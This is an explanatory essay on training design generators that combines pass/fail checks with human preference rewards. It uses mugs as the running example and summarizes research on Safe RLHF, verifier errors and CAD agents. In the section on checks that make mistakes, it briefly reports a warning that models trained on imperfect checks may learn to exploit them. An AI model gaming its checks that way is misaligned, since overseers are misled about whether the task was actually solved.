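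A gate suits demands because the developer doesn't have to decide how much beauty would make up for a broken leg, and the result doesn't change if raters' tastes do. But a strict gate also discards good designs. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of loss on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to mark automatically. Three rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they accepted only 10%, 39% and 68% of the right ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 92% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones.

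Gates are also awkward in training because a pass-or-fail reward gives a generator nothing to learn from when, for example, it makes four mugs and all of them leak. Cui and colleagues used ordered levels, which solve this by ranking the designs within each level.

Tao and colleagues combine a checker with a reward model in this way. The checker decides whether an answer passes. The reward model's score then places it within a narrow band:

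- from −α to α if it fails
- from 1 − β to 1 + β if it passes

With α and β both at 0.05, the best failing answer scores 0.05 and the worst passing answer scores 0.95. Every passing answer scores higher than every failing one as long as α + β is less than 1. If both were 0.6, a failing answer that raters liked could score higher than a passing one.

A small language model trained with both a checker and a reward model on problems with easily checked answers scored 66.3 on average on two sets of problems that are harder to mark. It scored 57.1 after training with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Simply blending the two signals tended to destabilize training. The gain was much smaller, 56.5 against 54.2 and 53.7, when the training problems were themselves hard to mark. Part of the larger gain came from a separate feature that gives more weight to problems on which the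 reward model's scores vary widely.

Ranking the failing answers helped more than ranking the passing ones. That may not be true for mugs if the people ranking them judge by looks. A reward model for maths can detect that an argument is nearly right, but a leaking mug's looks don't show how close it is to holding water. It would make more sense to rank leaking mugs by how slowly they leak, and to use votes only for the mugs that hold water.

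### A penalty that adjusts itself

The last row of the table doesn't specify who chooses λ. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the training process adjusts it. The researchers wanted a chatbot that was as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harm, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm, where C above zero means that an answer is harmful.

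The chatbot then learns to maximize

average R − λ · average C

While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm is penalized more heavily. Once the average is below the limit, λ falls, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. In the example with A and B, if the developer found too many failures, λ would rise past 3 and B would start to score higher than A.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable penalty with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one aim at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable penalty. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The penalty doesn't account for all of this drop, because after the first round they also added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

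The weakness is that the limit applies to an average. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every answer, but found that difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two answers whose costs are −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is harmful. Similarly, if one shelf could hold 10 kilograms more than it needs to and another 5 kilograms less, the two would meet the requirement on average, but the second would fall down.

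Their remedy is to replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that an unusually safe answer no longer cancels out an unsafe one. The two costs become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 now exceeds the limit. They tried this on a model whose average cost was already acceptable although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the ordinary average did not make the model safer, but training with the new version reduced the number of unsafe answers. The new version still works by penalizing unsafe answers during training, so some can remain.

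Later methods change other parts of the scheme:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model probably meets the limit.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while it writes each answer.

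An average limit suits artifacts when the requirement applies to a whole batch. A workshop with a monthly budget for plastic, for example, can let some mugs use more than their share if the total stays within budget. But when a handle must not snap, someone would still need to test each design after training.

Dai and colleagues' cost model, like their reward model, learned from human judgments, so neither would reflect a harm that crowdworkers can't recognize. A mug developer could avoid this by computing the cost from a simulation instead.

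### When the check makes mistakes

All these rules rely on the check being right. In the thin-wall example, half of the designs are thin and work 30% of the time, and the rest are thick and work 90% of the time. A check that is only mostly right might accept every working design and also 10% of the failing ones.

Of 100 thin designs, 30 work and pass. The other 70 don't work, but 7 of them pass anyway. So 37 thin designs pass, and 30 of those (81%) work. Of 100 thick designs, 91 pass, and 90 of those (99%) work.

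The rater looks only at designs that passed and picks a thin one if there is one. The chance that any given design is thin and passes is 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.185. The chance that none of 8 designs does so is 0.815⁸, or about 0.195. In the other 80.5% of batches the rater takes a thin design. In nearly all the rest the rater takes a thick one, since all 8 designs fail the check only about 3 times in 10,000. The chance of ending up with a working mug is therefore

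0.805 × 0.81 + 0.194 × 0.99 ≈ 0.85

or 85%. Without the check it was 30%.

| Designs generated | Preference alone | Check, then preference | Check, then a random pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 45% | 80% | 82% |
| 4 | 34% | 87% | 92% |
| 8 | 30% | 85% | 94% |
| 16 | 30% | 82% | 94% |
| Very many | 30% | 81% | 94% |

Generating more designs helps at first, because the check is less likely to reject them all. After four designs the third column starts to fall, because there is almost always a thin design that passed, and the rater picks it. Choosing at random among the accepted designs avoids this but ignores what the user likes.

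Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives exact formulas for both procedures. If a is the chance that a design works and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, a random pick from the accepted designs among N works with probability

(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

In the mug example, a is 0.6 and s is 0.64, so the result can never exceed 0.6/0.64, or 94%. If someone instead picks the accepted design with the highest score, the limit is the share of working designs among the highest-scoring accepted ones. In this example, those are the thin designs that passed, and 81% of them work.

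That figure could be much worse. Suppose the check measures the wall only near the rim, and raters love mugs with a narrow waist where the wall is dangerously thin. With enough designs to choose from, raters would always find one that passes the check and breaks at the waist. Selection by preference therefore favors designs that the check wrongly passes, if those designs are attractive.

Reducing false acceptances from 10% to 1% would raise the limit in the original example from 81% to 98%. Adding a second, independent check with the same 10% error rate would do the same. But independent checks are hard to get. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A second simulator that also treats prints as solid plastic would wrongly accept many of the same figurines.

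Wrongly rejecting good designs wastes them and also lowers the limit. If the check rejected half of the working thin designs, only 15 good ones would pass for every 7 bad ones, and the limit would drop to 68%.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) warns that models trained on imperfect checks may learn to exploit them instead of solving the task. It also found that programs that passed one set of tests often failed a larger set. Using the first set for both selecting and grading programs would have hidden these failures, so the final result needs to be measured with tests that played no part in choosing it.

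### Systems that use both signals

*ToolCAD* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to build parts in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, by calling its tools one at a time. After each call, FreeCAD reports whether the operation succeeded, and this result provides a small reward. When the part is finished, a reward model assesses from the full list of steps whether they produced the requested shape. The reward model was trained on examples that people had labelled after looking at the results.

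With this training, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 63.9% of the tasks, compared with 43.7% when it had only imitated successful examples. Leaving out the reward for each step made the results substantially worse. The success rate was still only 29.7% for parts made from five or more units.

The reward model judged 82.7% of test cases correctly, compared with 55.3% for an AI judge that looked at pictures. The failures the reward model caught included a missing unit and two solids combined in the wrong way, both nearly invisible in the pictures. Reading the steps therefore lets a judge detect some hidden properties, even though the people who supplied the labels worked by eye.

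Neither signal measures whether the object would work in use. FreeCAD reports success when it has drawn a cylinder, whether or not the mug needed one. The human labels record whether the shape matches the request, and nobody tested whether the object could bear a load.

*C-GLISp* (Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, 2021) needs no reward model trained in advance. It suggests one design or setting at a time, and after each trial a person says whether it was feasible, whether it was satisfactory, and whether it was better than the best one so far. The method uses these answers to estimate how good any untried option would be and how likely it is to be feasible. It then chooses the next trial by weighing estimated quality, the chances of being feasible and of being satisfactory, and how little is known about similar options.

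An earlier version of the method asks only which option is better. It can still expose an infeasible option, because that option loses its comparisons. On the hardest of three mathematical test problems, 96 of 100 runs with the extra questions ended with a feasible answer, against 66 with comparisons alone.

But when the simpler version found a feasible answer, it was usually a better one. In 28 of its 100 runs, the simpler version came within 5% of the best possible value, which the version with extra questions never did. The extra questions steer the search away from risky regions, and the best answer may lie close to one. Zhu and colleagues recommend the extra questions where a failed trial is expensive or dangerous. Someone printing cheap plastic hooks might reasonably prefer the simpler version, which fails more often but sometimes finds a better hook.

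In these tests, a program played the part of the person and always answered correctly. The method also assumes that the person answering has seen the outcome of a trial. Someone tuning a car's controller watches the car drive, but a rater comparing pictures of mugs has seen no trial and would be guessing whether a mug is feasible.

### Showing raters the test results

Developers could also keep the vote and give raters better information, such as a cutaway of the mug, a map of the stress in its handle, or a line stating how much weight it held. Raters can then apply knowledge that nobody wrote into a requirement. For example, they might notice in a cutaway that the cavity is open but too narrow to wash. They can also judge matters of degree. If one handle has a safety factor of 3 and another has 6 but looks clumsy, both pass the gate, and choosing between them is a matter of preference.

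Asking about function separately helps. When Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for one overall preference, their agreement rate was 61.65%. With separate questions, it was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right, but crowdworkers who were asked a single question apparently each weighed helpfulness against safety in their own way.

Extra displays can also mislead raters. Stress maps usually run from blue to red, and the software may set red to the highest stress in the part. A handle far from breaking will then have a bright red patch, just like one about to break. The map also shows stress only under the simulated load, so a rater who sees a mostly blue handle may trust it more than the test justifies.

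A generator trained on such votes would learn to produce objects with good maps and cutaways, which is an improvement only to the extent that these reflect the real object. If a test has a clear pass mark and raters would just follow it, rejecting objects that fail takes less work and is more reliable than showing raters the results. Raters saw no cutaways or stress maps in any of the large collections of votes on 3D objects described earlier, so it is unknown how much these would change the votes. Showing test results to a random half of the voters on a site like 3D Arena would be an inexpensive way to find out.

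### Who writes the requirements

Every rule except a pure vote requires someone to decide what counts as passing. Researchers who need tens of thousands of tasks usually derive the requirements from existing parts, as Cui and colleagues did. Singh and colleagues had AI models describe what each part is for, then kept only the claims that software could confirm from the original files, measurements or labelled test scenarios. Deriving requirements from existing parts is fast and consistent, but it can't reveal that the original part was wrong for the job.

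A language model can write tests for each new request, as in CADTests. This works for objects nobody has made before and doesn't require the user to know any engineering. But a model that misunderstands the request may write tests that repeat the misunderstanding, and its own design will pass them.

Engineers and standards committees may know of dangers that the user and the model both miss, but no committee will write a standard for a pen holder. Only the user knows whether the object will hold pens or hot tea. Zhu and colleagues' three questions let the user recognize a good result without specifying it, but only for the conditions the user tried.

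Even carefully written checks can fail to capture everything their writers meant. Chen and colleagues describe the checks in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* as proxies for the intended requirements and caution that passing them doesn't certify a part as ready for manufacture.

A sensible division of labour might have users state the purpose, software turn it into a list of measurable requirements, and a qualified person approve the list when a failure could injure someone. Users could then relax the requirements that are only wishes, but not those that protect other people. For example, someone choosing a kitchen stool may accept a risk to get slender legs, but guests and children will stand on it too.
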